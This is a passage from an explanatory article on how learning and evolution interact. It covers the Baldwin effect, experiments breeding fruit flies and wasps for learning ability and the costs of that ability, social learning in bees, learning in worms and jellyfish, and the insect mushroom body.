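The lower rows also suggest why some settings stay learnable. Hinton and Nowlan point out that a few trials are nearly always enough to set the last few switches, so there is very little selection for fixing them genetically. Going from two learnable switches to none raises fitness by only 0.4%. But this can't fully explain why the ?s levelled off at 45%, or nine switches per animal, because replacing one ? with a 1 at that point would raise average fitness by about 30%. A likelier explanation is that the simulation had no mutation. All the animals descended from a few early successes, and wherever all of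 those had a ?, the population had no 1s left for selection to favour.

The model also assumes that an animal can tell when it has found the useful pattern. Hinton and Nowlan note that this ability must exist before learning can guide evolution, so evolution has to build the reward first. They add that some traits now specified by genes may once have been goals that ancestors had to reach through their own behaviour.

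### Was learning necessary?

Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution never solved the problem without learning. They argued that even if a perfect animal appeared, mating would break up its pattern of genes. Santos and colleagues disagreed, calculating that the pattern would tend to spread. When a perfect animal mates with a random one, the child inherits the whole pattern with a probability of about 1/19. With a fitness of 20, the perfect animal can expect about 20 such matings, and so slightly more than one perfect child.

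In 14 of 100 runs without learning, again with 1,000 animals, the perfect pattern took over the population within 150 generations. With about 10,000 animals, it was almost certain to do so. With 100,000, it took 28 generations on average, not much longer than with learning. By one estimate, adding one animal helped about as much as adding ten learning trials.

Learning is still an efficient way to search, because a trial takes far fewer resources than growing a new body. But the benefit depends on the size of the population and the difficulty of the problem. A population of a million would probably contain the perfect animal in its first generation, so the most numerous species need the least help from learning on a problem of this size. Santos and colleagues found that on a harder problem, with 30 genes and still only 1,000 trials, learners would need more than 1,000 generations.

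Evolution can reward partial solutions even without learning. Houghton removed learning and put the animals into random groups of four. A group succeeded if, for each of the 20 properties, at least one member had the right gene. The average number of right genes per animal rose quickly to 16, then slowly towards 20. At an average of 16, a group already succeeds 97% of the time, so there is again little pressure to get the remaining genes right.

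How much the Baldwin effect matters in nature depends on how often a trait is useful only when it is complete. If small genetic improvements usually bring small benefits, selection can build the trait without help from learning, and Hinton and Nowlan concede that the effect would then be of little interest. Santos and colleagues say that it still lacks convincing evidence more than a century after Baldwin proposed it.

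### When learning slows evolution down

Learning can also have the opposite effect, often called the hiding effect. If every animal learns the right behaviour whatever its genes, animals with better genes have no advantage, and those genes don't spread.

Which effect is stronger depends on the ratio between animals' fitnesses. Suppose two flies lay the same number of eggs, but only eggs on the right fruit survive. Fly A inherits a tendency to lay 50% of its eggs there, and fly B 60%.

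| What learning does | Fly A | Fly B | B's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| Closes half of each fly's gap to 100% | 75% | 80% | 7% |
| Adds 20 percentage points to both | 70% | 80% | 14% |
| Raises both by a fifth | 60% | 72% | 20% |
| Raises A by a tenth and B by three tenths | 55% | 78% | 42% |

Learning speeds up evolution only when it raises fitness by a larger proportion in animals born with better behaviour than in those born with worse. Adding the same number of percentage points to both slows evolution, because it shrinks the relative difference between them. In *The effect of learning on the evolution of new courtship behavior*, Morier-Genoud and Kawecki (2015) expect learning to hide genetic differences from selection in most realistic situations, because animals born far from the best behaviour usually have the most to gain from learning.

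*How adaptive learning affects evolution* (Sznajder, Sabelis and Egas, 2012) reviewed the conflicting models and traced their disagreements to three choices that modellers make, including how learning changes behaviour, which varies between the rows of the table above, and how behaviour translates into fitness. If learning moves every animal the same distance towards the best behaviour, it speeds up evolution where each further step multiplies fitness by more than the last, and slows it where each step multiplies fitness by less.

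The modeller's remaining choice is the period over which to measure the speed of evolution, and Hinton and Nowlan's simulation shows why it matters. Learning helps evolution enormously in the first 20 generations, but near the fitness peak it hides almost all of the advantage of having more connections innate. An animal born with all 20 connections is 20 times as fit as one born with 19 if neither can learn, but only about 0.2% fitter if the second animal can learn the missing connection. The whole pattern became innate in the successful runs without learning, but never in the runs with learning.

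Morier-Genoud and Kawecki looked for a realistic case in which learning would speed up evolution, and found one in courtship. They simulated 2,500 animals. Each male inherited a courtship strength between 0 and 1. Females ignored males at 0.2 or below, inspected those above 0.2 and readily mated with those above 0.8. Each inspection encouraged a male to court more strongly next time. Males that females ignored got no feedback, so learning helped only those that inherited a strength above 0.2.

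Moderate learning sped up evolution the most. If each inspection adds 0.08, a male that starts at 0.3 needs seven inspections to pass 0.8, and one that starts at 0.6 needs three. If each adds 0.32, the same males need two and one, so their genes make much less difference. When strong courtship also reduced a male's chance of surviving to breed, the trait could evolve only with learning.

Learning can also change the direction of evolution, though the usual focus is on its speed (Aguilar, Bennati and Helbing, 2019, *How learning can change the course of evolution*). For example, after people learned to keep cattle for milk, selection favoured genes that let adults digest it (Laland, Toyokawa and Oudman, 2020, *Animal learning as a source of developmental bias*). Feeding traditions in killer whales have likewise favoured particular genes that affect digestion and body form. In both cases, genes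 adapted the body to a learned skill, whereas in the Baldwin effect the skill itself becomes innate.

### Flies, orange and pineapple

Mery and Kawecki (2004), in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila*, tested whether learning speeds up or slows down genetic evolution in living fruit flies. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary ecology of learning*, later called this experiment the first direct evidence that learning can do either, depending on the circumstances.

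In each generation, 150 flies from every line spent nine hours in a dark cage with two dishes of jelly, one made with orange juice and one with pineapple juice. The experimenters supplied fresh dishes every three hours. They bred the next generation of the Innate Orange and Innate Pineapple lines from 250 eggs laid on the named fruit in the last three hours. They selected the Learning Orange and Learning Pineapple lines the same way, but for the first three hours the other fruit's jelly contained quinine, a bitter chemical that kills fly larvae. The later dishes contained no quinine, but a fly that remembered the taste would still avoid that fruit in the last three hours.

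Each of these regimes began with eight separate lines, and so did a control regime in which the favoured fruit alternated every generation. The experiment ran for 47 generations of 14 days each. After 23 and 46 generations, Mery and Kawecki measured innate preference by letting flies from every line choose between the two fruits, with no quinine at any stage. Before selection began, the flies laid 58% of their eggs on orange.

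Under selection for pineapple, innate preference shifted further towards pineapple in lines that had the chance to learn. At generation 46, the Learning Pineapple lines laid 45–52% of their eggs on pineapple, compared with 41–43% for the Innate Pineapple lines and 40% for the controls. But under selection for orange, innate preference shifted less towards orange in lines that had the chance to learn than in those that didn't, and this difference was statistically significant at both generations (P = 0.045 and 0.023).

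The pineapple result was less certain. The difference was significant at generation 23 (P = 0.024), but at generation 46 it was significant only when the analysis included the middle three hours as well as the last three (P = 0.027). An accidental insecticide poisoning at generation 27 had killed 14 of the 39 remaining lines, leaving four lines of each pineapple type. The evidence that learning had opposite effects in the two directions was stronger, with P = 0.004 at the first test and 0.017 at the second.

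It is unclear why the direction mattered. Mery and Kawecki suggest that learning may have been most helpful to flies that already leaned towards pineapple, as in the last row of the fly table. The Learning Pineapple lines that learned best did tend to have the strongest innate preference for pineapple, but with only eight lines, and later four, the correlation fell just short of significance. Another possible explanation is that flies prefer to lay eggs where others have laid. A rare fly that preferred pineapple might then have followed the others to orange until the quinine drove them away from it.

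Both explanations face the difficulty that the learned avoidance did not last. When the experimenters trained Learning Pineapple flies to avoid orange, as they had in every generation, the effect had vanished by the last three hours. The flies may have gone back to the orange dish, found that it was no longer bitter and stopped avoiding it. But eggs laid on orange left no descendants. Mery and Kawecki point out that learning could still have mattered if a small minority kept avoiding orange. If one fly in ten did so, the test would probably have missed it, but if those flies also had the strongest innate preference for pineapple, their genes would have spread faster.

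## What happens when fruit flies are bred in worlds that reward learning?

The 2004 experiment with orange and pineapple kept the better fruit the same in every generation and measured how learning affected instinct. Two years earlier, Mery and Kawecki had published a companion experiment in which the better fruit kept changing, to test whether the flies would become better learners. *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003) gives the full design and results.

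Researchers had already bred flies and rats for learning by scoring each animal on a task and letting the best scorers reproduce. This method, called artificial selection, shows that a population has the genetic variation needed for better learning. It can't show whether better learning would benefit the animals overall, because high scorers get to breed even if they have other defects. Mery and Kawecki instead used experimental evolution. They made the flies' environment change in a chosen pattern and let the flies' own egg-laying determine whose genes were passed on, so a fly that learned well but laid far fewer eggs had no advantage.

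After dozens of generations, the researchers measure learning by training some of the flies and seeing how far the training shifts their choices. They measure unlearned preference by offering the same choice to untrained flies. Control populations go through the same routine without the factor the researchers are testing.

### Fifty-one generations of bitter fruit

Mery and Kawecki started with eight selected lines and eight control lines, all descended from 2,000 flies caught in Basel. They used the same nine-hour routine as for the learning lines of 2004. Quinine marked one of the two fruits for the first three hours, and the next generation came from eggs laid on the other fruit in the last three. But this time the bitter fruit was pineapple in odd-numbered generations and orange in even-numbered ones. The control lines went through the same alternation without quinine.

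An inherited preference for either fruit was therefore right in only half of the generations, while the quinine always marked the fruit to avoid. The flies disliked quinine from the start and laid only 1.8% of their eggs on the bitter jelly. But once the quinine was removed, the first generation showed no sign of remembering which fruit had contained it.

Within a year, by about generation 15, the selected flies were consistently laying more of their eggs on the correct fruit than the controls were during the middle three hours. By generation 17, they were also doing so during the last three hours. Most of the improvement came in the first 20 generations. The insecticide accident at generation 27 killed one selected line and one control line, and the researchers suspended selection for five generations to let the others recover. Progress was slower afterwards, perhaps because the shrunken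 populations had lost some of their genetic variation.

The behavioural change behind this was modest. Untrained flies laid about 58% of their eggs on orange, so a fly that learned nothing put 58% of its eggs on the right fruit in one generation and 42% in the next. Fitness multiplies from generation to generation, so the right average is the geometric mean, √(0.58 × 0.42), or about 0.494. If learning moves a little over seven percentage points of the eggs to the right fruit each generation, the mean rises to √(0.653 × 0.493), or about 0.567. That is 15% higher, the same advantage that Mery calculated for the selected flies at generation 23.

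Unlearned preference didn't change. At generations 23 and 46, untrained flies from the selected lines, the control lines and the original stock divided their eggs between the fruits in about the same way, as the theory predicts when no fixed preference is right for long.

Flies can lay more eggs on the correct fruit without being better learners, for example if they taste quinine more keenly or tell the fruits apart more easily. Mery tested several such explanations. After 315 minutes of training, control flies avoided the bitter fruit as strongly as selected flies did, so quinine was equally unpleasant to both. The two groups also responded alike to increasingly dilute juices. But the selected flies learned faster and remembered longer. A single 45-minute session changed their choices, while the controls needed three sessions to learn to avoid pineapple and five for orange. After five sessions,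 both groups did equally well at first, but the controls had lost the effect after two hours, while the selected flies still showed it after three.

### A better learner, or a better judge of fruit?

The selected lines also learned better than the controls on tasks they had not been selected for, such as choosing between apple and tomato, which none of their ancestors had encountered in the experiment. Kawecki describes a harder test, in which flies were exposed to one odour in a stream of air while a machine shook them violently, and then to a second odour without shaking. When offered a choice between the two odours in a T-shaped maze, the selected flies avoided the odour paired with shaking more than the controls did. They also remembered the association better 24 hours after repeated, spaced training, although their selection had required a memory of only a few hours.

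In the jelly task, a fly discovers quinine by landing on a dish and tasting it, but in the shaking task, nothing it does affects what happens. Psychologists often treat these as different forms of learning. Both improved together here, which suggests that selection had changed something fairly general about how flies learn to avoid things.

Kawecki reports that one selection experiment failed to improve flies' ability to avoid an odour paired with mechanical shock. Another improved a skill that males have to learn, recognising females that will not mate. After 21 generations, males from populations where the sexes lived together for two weeks in each generation were better at this than males from populations where they met females for only 18 hours.

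### Changing fixity and reliability separately

In the 2002 experiment, fixed preferences were useless and experience was perfectly reliable, so the experiment could not show which of these conditions mattered. In 2009, Dunlap and Stephens used the quinine method again, but varied the two conditions separately over 30 generations. They changed how consistently the same choice stayed right (fixity) and how consistently the quinine marked the wrong one (reliability).

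The results matched the rule that learning should evolve when reliability is greater than fixity. In her thesis, written under the name Dunlap-Lehtilä, Dunlap reports that the same two quantities also determined where non-learning evolved.

One of Mery and Kawecki's results fits this rule less well. Fixity was as high as possible in their 2004 experiment, so any drawback to learning should have favoured instinct, yet learning ability evolved in these constant worlds too. The rule compares experience with an inherited preference that already suits the world, and these flies didn't have one. They started out laying around 40% of their eggs on pineapple, so when flies were selected for pineapple, learning could improve their choices while the instinct was still evolving. Fixity may therefore predict how a population eventually evolves better than how it evolves in the first few dozen generations.

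### Flies that learn about smells, and flies that learn about colours

Animals learn some things much more easily than others. *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning of learning* gives the best-known case, in which rats readily connect a stomach illness with something they tasted earlier, but not with a light or a sound. They connect an electric shock more easily with sights and sounds than with tastes. Psychologists call this kind of inherited readiness prepared learning. *Origins of Knowledge* lists a similar bias in foraging birds, which learn more easily to leave a place where they have just found food than to return to it.

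The usual explanation is that in the past taste predicted illness, while sights and sounds predicted injury. For wild rats, this can only be a guess about their ancestors. Dunlap and Stephens made the idea testable by controlling which cues were reliable as populations of flies evolved. In a study published in 2014, they paired quinine with an odour or a colour and varied the reliability of each pairing independently, so that odour was a good predictor and colour a poor one for some populations, and the reverse for others. After 40 generations, flies learned better about the type of cue that had been reliable for their population than about the other type. Dunlap told UMSL (2014), the news site of the University of Missouri–St. Louis, that their model had predicted this.

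A fly shouldn't learn equally about two cues if one is more reliable. Suppose that a bad experience with a smell correctly predicts what to avoid 90% of the time, and a bad experience with a colour does so 60% of the time. If the two cues are independent, the best weight for a cue that is right with probability *r* is ln[*r*/(1 − *r*)], which gives 2.2 for the smell and 0.4 for the colour. The smell should therefore count more than five times as much, and when the cues disagree, it is right six times out of seven. A colour that is right only half the time gets a weight of zero, because using it would only add noise to the fly's choices.

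So a species can evolve to learn more about one part of its world and less about another, and a single score for learning ability would not show this. Prepared learning is also partly innate. The fly has to learn which smell is bad, but it inherits the tendency to learn from smells rather than other cues.

Other laboratories can't re-examine these flies. Cognition on the Wing's *experimental evolution of cognition*, a page from Dunlap's laboratory, reports that the evolved populations died out during the pandemic shutdown, so the group works from data it had already collected.

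### Did learning evolve, or did selection stop suppressing it?

Hollis and Guillette, in *Associative Learning in Insects*, accept these results but dispute what they mean. If learning evolves only under certain conditions, they argue, some insects should have lost it or never had it, yet researchers have found it throughout the major insect groups. Even the larvae of antlions can learn, though they sit and wait for prey and seem to have little use for learning. They conclude that any nervous system can form associations. In their view, models like Dunlap and Stephens's describe when selection overrides learning but do not explain how learning arose.

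The fly data support much of this. With enough training, Mery's control flies could learn as much as the selected flies, which differed only in needing less training and forgetting more slowly. No experiment has started with an animal that could not learn and produced one that could. But these experiments do explain why one species learns faster than another, or learns about different things, which is the question when comparing short-lived animals with long-lived ones.

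Hollis and Guillette also suggest that the disadvantages biologists attribute to learning may come from more complex mental skills. This is harder to reconcile with the fly results, because connecting a fruit with a bitter taste is one of the simplest kinds of learning, and the lines that became good at it became worse in other ways.

### What better learning costs

Fly populations can become better at learning in about 20 generations, and wild flies may not have done so because good learners are at a disadvantage in other ways. At generation 37, Mery tested how well larvae from five selected lines and five control lines could compete for food. Selected and control flies look identical, so he made each line compete with a standard laboratory strain that has white eyes. He put ten eggs from a line and ten from the white-eyed strain in a vial with 125, 50 or 25 milligrams of yeast, then counted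 the adults of each eye colour that emerged.

Larvae from the selected and control lines each competed against a mutant strain that normally competes badly. With plenty of yeast, the selected and control lines did equally well. With less, by Kawecki's figures, the control lines made up about 80% of the survivors and the selected lines only about 55%, so the good learners did little better than the mutants. Inbreeding in the small selected populations could have produced weak larvae, but crosses between different selected lines, which should have undone the damage, competed no better.

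The larvae in this test had never learned anything about fruit. Mery therefore calls the loss a constitutive cost, meaning one that comes with having the ability to learn, whether or not the animal uses it. He didn't know what caused the loss, but suspected that the larvae were putting more resources into their nervous systems.

This disadvantage did not affect the selected lines during the selection experiment, because each generation of 250 eggs developed in a bottle with ample food. For each white-eyed fly that survived, there were four survivors from the control lines but only 1.2 from the selected lines. If the selected and control larvae competed with each other in the same proportions, a shortage would cut the learners' success to about 0.3 times that of the controls. By this rough calculation, a 15% gain from learning in every generation would disappear if shortages came more often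 than about once in eight generations. Fruit flies lay many eggs on small patches of food that soon disappear, so such shortages may well be common in nature.

Using the learning ability may also harm the flies. At generation 57, Mery kept groups of 100 flies for 24 days and, in half of the cages, gave them a new fruit to avoid every day. Selected flies with these daily lessons produced fewer eggs than flies from the same lines without lessons, while control flies produced as many eggs with lessons as without. The selected flies' learning also got worse towards the end, which did not happen to flies of the same age that had lived on ordinary food. Mery didn't count deaths during the experiment, so some of the drop in eggs may have come from flies dying sooner.

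Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that populations selected for learning lived 15% less long on average than unselected ones. They also tested flies that had become long-lived through other selection, and found that these learned almost 40% worse than their controls when young, though the difference disappeared with age. Finding the trade-off in both directions makes it much less likely that the selected lines had picked up an unrelated harmful gene by chance. Kawecki reports a similar reversal for food, in which flies bred to develop on very poor food learned less well as adults.

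These drawbacks are limited to certain traits. Burger and colleagues found that selection had no effect on survival from egg to adult, speed of development or resistance to drying out. Two other experiments found no trade-off between learning and resistance to parasites. Kawecki doubts that the shorter lifespan matters much outside the laboratory, because few wild flies grow old. He considers the larvae's weaker ability to compete much more important.

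### Wasps that learn better at little cost

The parasitoid wasp *Nasonia vitripennis* lays its eggs in or on fly pupae, which its young then eat. *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning* (Kraaijeveld, Oostra and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment in which females found pupae on a yellow or a blue background. A day later, the researchers gave the females a choice between the two colours. In four selected lines, they bred only from females that chose the colour on which they had been trained. In four control lines, they picked the mothers at random.

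Ten generations of this raised the selected lines' score from 23 to 34, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. This is equivalent to going from about 62% correct choices to 67%. In *What are the costs of learning?*, Liefting, Rohmann and colleagues (2019) then looked for drawbacks. The selected wasps were as large as the controls, had as much fat and carried as many ripe eggs, and a later test found no difference in the number of offspring. Better memory at 24 hours did not weaken memory over the following days. Earlier work on the same lines had also found no difference in brain size.

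Liefting and colleagues also report no significant difference in lifespan between selected and control wasps. They followed 160 females from each group until the last one died after 62 days, and the selected wasps' survival curve stayed below the controls' throughout. The selected wasps' estimated risk of dying at any given time was 1.22 times that of the controls, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.88 to 1.69. If the risk of dying were the same at every age, that ratio would mean a life about 18% shorter, but the risk rises with age, so the real reduction would be smaller. The data are therefore compatible with no reduction in lifespan, and also with a reduction like the one Burger and colleagues measured in flies.

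The researchers then bred the wasps for another 22 generations, with no selection in some lines and selection only once every six or seven generations in others. If good learning greatly reduced fitness, it should fade quickly without selection. At generation 32, the lines without further selection still scored 17 points above the controls, and the lines with occasional selection scored 25 points above them. Liefting and colleagues interpreted the gap between the two groups as a slow return towards the original level in the unselected lines, and so as a sign of a small constitutive cost. But the occasionally selected lines had also been through three extra rounds of selection, so some of the gap may reflect further improvement in those lines. Scores varied too much between generations for a comparison with generation 10 to show which explanation is right.

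This leaves only weak evidence that better learning puts wasps at a large disadvantage, but it doesn't contradict the results in flies. The wasps lived in comfortable conditions with honey and water, and Mery's fly larvae also showed no disadvantage until food ran short. Nobody made the wasp larvae compete with those of another strain on a crowded host. The selected wasps had also improved by only a few percentage points, which may be too little to cause a large disadvantage.

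### How far do the results apply outside the laboratory?

Wild flies vary genetically in how well they learn. For *Quantitative genetics of learning ability and resistance to stress in Drosophila melanogaster* (2015), Nepoux, Babin and colleagues collected 400 flies in the Swiss canton of Valais, bred inbred lines from them and crossed the twelve surviving lines in all 144 combinations. After training, between 73% and 83% of the flies chose the safe odour, depending on the line. Most of the difference that they could trace to parentage was the kind that selection can act on. They found no genetic correlation between learning and survival on poor food, speed of development or resistance to a bacterial infection.

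This looks like evidence against the trade-offs in the selected lines, but the test could have missed them. With only twelve lines, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.58 to be statistically significant. Nepoux and colleagues also raised larvae on poor food without a competing strain, and they measured memory within a few minutes of training, whereas Mery's flies had evolved to remember for hours. Still, a trade-off strong enough to hold back learning in every environment should have shown up to some degree in the data, so learning more likely comes at the expense of other traits under some conditions and has little effect on them under others.

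Comparing wild populations is another way to test the theory. *Drosophila subobscura*, a European relative of the laboratory fruit fly, has colonised Chile. *Introduced Drosophila subobscura populations perform better than native populations* compared Chilean and European flies by training groups of 12 females for 12 hours with banana and strawberry jelly, one of which was laced with quinine. The Chilean flies did better only because they laid more eggs; the two groups learned about equally well. It is hard to say whether the theory predicts better learning on the new continent without knowing how reliable the cues were in either place.

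Flies can also adapt to an uncertain world without learning more. *Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation* reports a recent experiment that exposed fruit flies to heat over many generations. The flies evolved to survive hot periods better when these came predictably, but changed how they reproduced when the heat came at random.

The main obstacle is measuring fixity and reliability in nature, where researchers cannot set them as they do in the laboratory. Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, point out that comparisons between species rely on untestable assumptions about the evolutionary past, and that even in the present the relevant kinds of change can be hard to identify and measure. There is some evidence that flies use learning outside a cage. *Drosophila rely on learning while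 foraging under semi-natural conditions* tested flies that had learned about two fruit odours by releasing them among baited traps in a greenhouse, but this kind of experiment cannot show how often the associations a wild fly could learn hold true.

Laboratory populations are also much smaller than wild ones. Mery's lines had about 150 adults in each generation, so by the 1/(2Nₑ) rule chance would outweigh selection on any advantage or disadvantage smaller than roughly 0.3%. In a wild population with an effective size of a million, selection can act on differences thousands of times smaller. Learning might reduce a wasp's fertility by half a percent, which Liefting and colleagues could not have detected with 40 females in each group, but which would be enough to keep better learning from spreading in a large wild population.

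## How much do small-brained animals learn?

Selective breeding can make flies learn better, but that doesn't show how much flies and other small animals normally learn. Zador claims that most insect behaviour is innate but gives no count to support this, and it isn't obvious what one would count. Experiments can still show which parts of a small animal's behaviour change with experience, and by how much.

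### Flies loose in a greenhouse

Most laboratory tests confine insects with strong stimuli that they can't avoid, and the results don't always carry over to freer conditions. Honeybees in the laboratory remember flowers that they associate with danger, but in the field they apparently can't learn to avoid flowers where crab spiders hunt. A male fruit fly shut in with an unwilling female stops courting even willing ones for several hours, but he doesn't do this when he has more room. Both examples come from *Drosophila rely on learning while foraging under semi-natural conditions*, in which Kawecki's group looked for learning in flies that could move freely.

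The researchers tested the flies in 6-by-14-metre greenhouses crowded with potted plants. In the most demanding version, flies with no experience of apple or orange flew free for 24 hours among eight dishes, each half apple jelly and half orange jelly. The orange half contained bitter quinine in four runs, and the apple half contained it in four others. The researchers then replaced the dishes with eight pairs of traps, each pair having one apple trap and one orange trap. Each run used 800 to 1,400 flies, and the traps caught about a third of them. Where orange had been bitter, 72% of the trapped flies were in apple traps, compared with 47% where apple had been bitter.

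Other flies learned about the two fruits in the laboratory and then spent a night in the greenhouse without either fruit. They still favoured the better-tasting one 13 to 16 hours later, a long time for an insect that may live only a week or so in the wild.

Learning shifted the flies' preferences but did not overturn them. In a comparison group of flies that had found both fruits palatable, 37% of those caught in autumn 2011 were in apple traps, compared with 67% in a different greenhouse the following September. This 30-point difference, whatever caused it, is larger than the 25-point shift that learning produced. But a modest shift can still matter a great deal. If the fruit a fly prefers were deadly, choosing it 80% of the time instead of 90% would double the fly's chance of survival.

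Flies can also revise what they have learned. In the simplest account of learning, the Rescorla-Wagner model, each experience closes a fixed fraction *k* of the gap between what the animal expects, *w*, and what it actually gets, *u*:

Δ*w* = *k*(*u* − *w*)

The number of experiences needed to get halfway to the new value is then ln 2 / −ln(1 − *k*), which depends only on *k*. An animal that learns this way should take as long to reverse an association as it took to form it.

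Foley, Marjoram and Nuzhdin (2017), in *Basic reversal-learning capacity in flies suggests rudiments of complex cognition*, found that flies changed their food preference faster the second time a food turned bitter. The researchers put groups of five females in a small chamber with pineapple-flavored food at one end and grapefruit-flavored food at the other. After eight hours they made one food bitter with caffeine, and two hours later they switched the caffeine to the other. Across about 120 groups from six genetic strains, the flies got halfway to their final preference in 15 minutes at first and in 10.7 minutes after the switch. If each minute counts as one experience, *k*, the share of the remaining gap closed per experience, rose from about 4.5% to 6.3%.

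The reversal always came second, so the flies' growing familiarity with the chamber may explain part of the gain. An earlier study found the opposite result in flies that got a burst of heat when they turned the wrong way in flight in response to a visual cue. Those flies had only 15 minutes of training before the reversal, and they were learning about sights, not smells and tastes. The speed-up may therefore hold only for some kinds of learning.

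### Bees that learn from other bees

Bumblebees can learn actions that no wild bee needs. In *Bumblebees acquire alternative puzzle-box solutions via social learning*, Bridges, MaBouDi and colleagues (2023) trained one bee to open a puzzle box in one of two ways and returned her to her colony. Her method spread to other bees, which kept to it even after discovering the alternative. Some bees in colonies without a trained demonstrator also opened the boxes, though less proficiently.

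In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) built a box in which a bee had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, before she could push a red tab and uncover sugar solution. Three colonies without a demonstrator had access to closed boxes for a total of 36, 36 and 72 hours, spread over 12 or 24 days. No bee opened a box, and a bee pushed a blue tab all the way only once. Bees trained as demonstrators needed about two days of training, and the researchers had to put a temporary reward under the blue tab to get them started.

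They then paired 15 untrained bees with demonstrators for up to 13 hours of joint foraging. Five of the 15 learned to open the box without getting a reward for the first step. Those five had spent an average of 1,153 seconds close behind a demonstrator while it worked, compared with 623 seconds for the other ten, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.059).

The method of demonstration may also have mattered. Some demonstrators squeezed past both tabs in one movement, and others pushed the tabs separately. All five successes came from the ten bees whose demonstrators squeezed past both tabs. The evidence is weak, because this would happen by chance about 8% of the time if the method made no difference.

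Giurfa (2012), in *Social Learning in Insects*, argues that the important question is how insects manage such feats, because simple associations may explain some of them. An observer might associate the sight of another bee at the blue tab with sugar, then go to the tab and push it without understanding that one tab blocks the other. The trained demonstrators often pushed the red tab first even after they had mastered the sequence, which suggests that they didn't fully understand it either.

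Honeybees learn from one another in nature. A forager that has found good food more than about 100 metres away performs a waggle dance inside the hive. She runs in a straight line while shaking her abdomen, loops back and repeats the run. The run's angle from the vertical indicates the direction of the food relative to the sun, and the run's duration indicates the distance. Karl von Frisch, who decoded the dance, thought that instinct governed most of what bees do and wrote that the bee's brain "is not made for thinking". According to *The cognitive side of communication in social insects*, a 2025 review, biologists long considered the dance entirely innate.

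In *A Method for Studying Social Signal Learning of the Waggle Dance*, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2023) tested whether honeybees learn the dance from experienced dancers, using five pairs of colonies. One colony in each pair consisted of 2,800 workers that were all a day old, so the first to forage had no experienced dancers to follow. The other had bees of all ages. The researchers trained foragers to visit a feeder 150 metres away and filmed the first dances of five bees per colony, when the bees were nine or ten days old.

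Honeybees without experienced dancers to learn from still danced, and their dances indicated where the food was. But the dances were more disorderly, the direction varied more from one run to the next, and the runs indicated too great a distance. Twenty days later, the same bees danced in better order and indicated direction more consistently, but they still signalled too great a distance. Dong and colleagues conclude that the way bees encode distance is largely genetic but may be partly passed from one generation of workers to the next. Ken Tan, one of the researchers, told the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2023) that experienced dancers may pass on a distance code suited to the local landscape, because bees judge distance by how much scenery moves past their eyes.

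A colony of bees of the same age lacks both dancers and older workers to run the hive, and the experimental colonies also started without eggs or larvae, so their young bees may have developed differently. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the later improvement could also have come from age or from practice in flying and dancing.

### Learning without much of a brain

The worm *C. elegans* can learn, although it has only 302 neurons. Few people believed this when researchers published the first map of its nervous system in 1986, according to *Nematode mind* (Zwoinska, Paida and colleagues, 2025). Their experiment used a standard test based on butanone, a bacterial chemical that attracts the worms. They kept worms without food for an hour, some in a butanone solution and others in a plain one. They then put each group on a plate with butanone on one side and alcohol on the other, and scored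 it from 1 (all at the butanone) to −1 (all at the alcohol). Normal worms from the plain solution scored about 0.70, and those from the butanone solution scored about 0.13.

This drop could also occur because the worms' sense of smell tires. But in other experiments, worms that smelled butanone while feeding became more attracted to it, so fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Worms can also learn to avoid harmful bacteria after becoming ill, and some researchers report that their descendants inherit the avoidance for several generations. If that disputed finding holds up, worms can pass on some of what they learn in the inner loop without changes to their DNA sequence.

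Jellyfish have no central brain. The fingernail-sized Caribbean box jellyfish has four sense organs called rhopalia around the edge of its bell, each with eyes and about a thousand nerve cells. It lives among mangrove roots and has to judge how close they are. In the University of Copenhagen's *Jellyfish are smarter than you think* (2023), Anders Garm, who led the research with Jan Bielecki, says scientists once presumed that jellyfish could manage only the simplest learning, such as getting used to a constant sound or touch.

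The researchers put jellyfish in a tank whose patterned wall looked farther away than it was, so the animals kept bumping into it. Within seven and a half minutes they bumped into it half as often, according to Scimex's *Even without a central brain, you can train a jellyfish*. The team then tested a rhopalium on its own, pairing a visual pattern with a signal that simulated a collision. Advanced Science News' *Box jellyfish show surprising ability to learn without a brain* reports that after five training sessions, the organ's pacemaker, which sets the rhythm of swimming, responded to the pattern. It did not respond when the pattern and the collision signal came separately.

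This rules out a general increase in excitability and shows that the learning doesn't require the rest of the animal. According to *Associative learning* (2023), a commentary in the same journal, nobody had convincingly demonstrated this kind of learning in jellyfish or their relatives before. Bielecki suggests that learning may be a basic property of nerve cells. Jellyfish have one of the simplest nervous systems, so the finding also supports Hollis and Guillette's claim that any nervous system can form associations.

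### How the mushroom body learns

Insects do much of their learning about odours in the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures in the brain. In a fruit fly, about 150 neurons carry odour signals from the first smell centre of the brain to roughly 2,000 Kenyon cells in each mushroom body. Each Kenyon cell takes input from six or seven of these neurons, in a nearly random pattern, and fires only when several of them are active together. A large inhibitory neuron also quiets the Kenyon cells when too many fire. As a result, any one odour activates only about 5 to 10% of them.

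The Kenyon cells connect to a few dozen output neurons, some of which promote approach and others avoidance. Other neurons release dopamine, a chemical signal, onto particular stretches of these connections. Some of these dopamine neurons respond to punishments such as a bitter taste, and others to rewards such as sugar. If dopamine arrives while a Kenyon cell is active, the connection from that cell to the nearby output neuron weakens. Punishment mostly weakens the connections that promote approach, while reward mostly weakens those that promote avoidance.

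Suppose that each odour activates 100 of 2,000 Kenyon cells. Two unrelated odours then share about five cells (100 × 100 / 2,000). Suppose also that each active cell adds one unit to an approach output and one to an avoidance output, and that a lesson halves the connections it affects:

| Situation | Approach | Avoidance | Balance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any odour, before training | 100 | 100 | 0 |
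| Odour A, after pairing with a bitter taste | 50 | 100 | −50 |
| Odour B, never paired with anything | 97.5 | 100 | −2.5 |
| Odour A, after later pairing with sugar | 50 | 50 | 0 |

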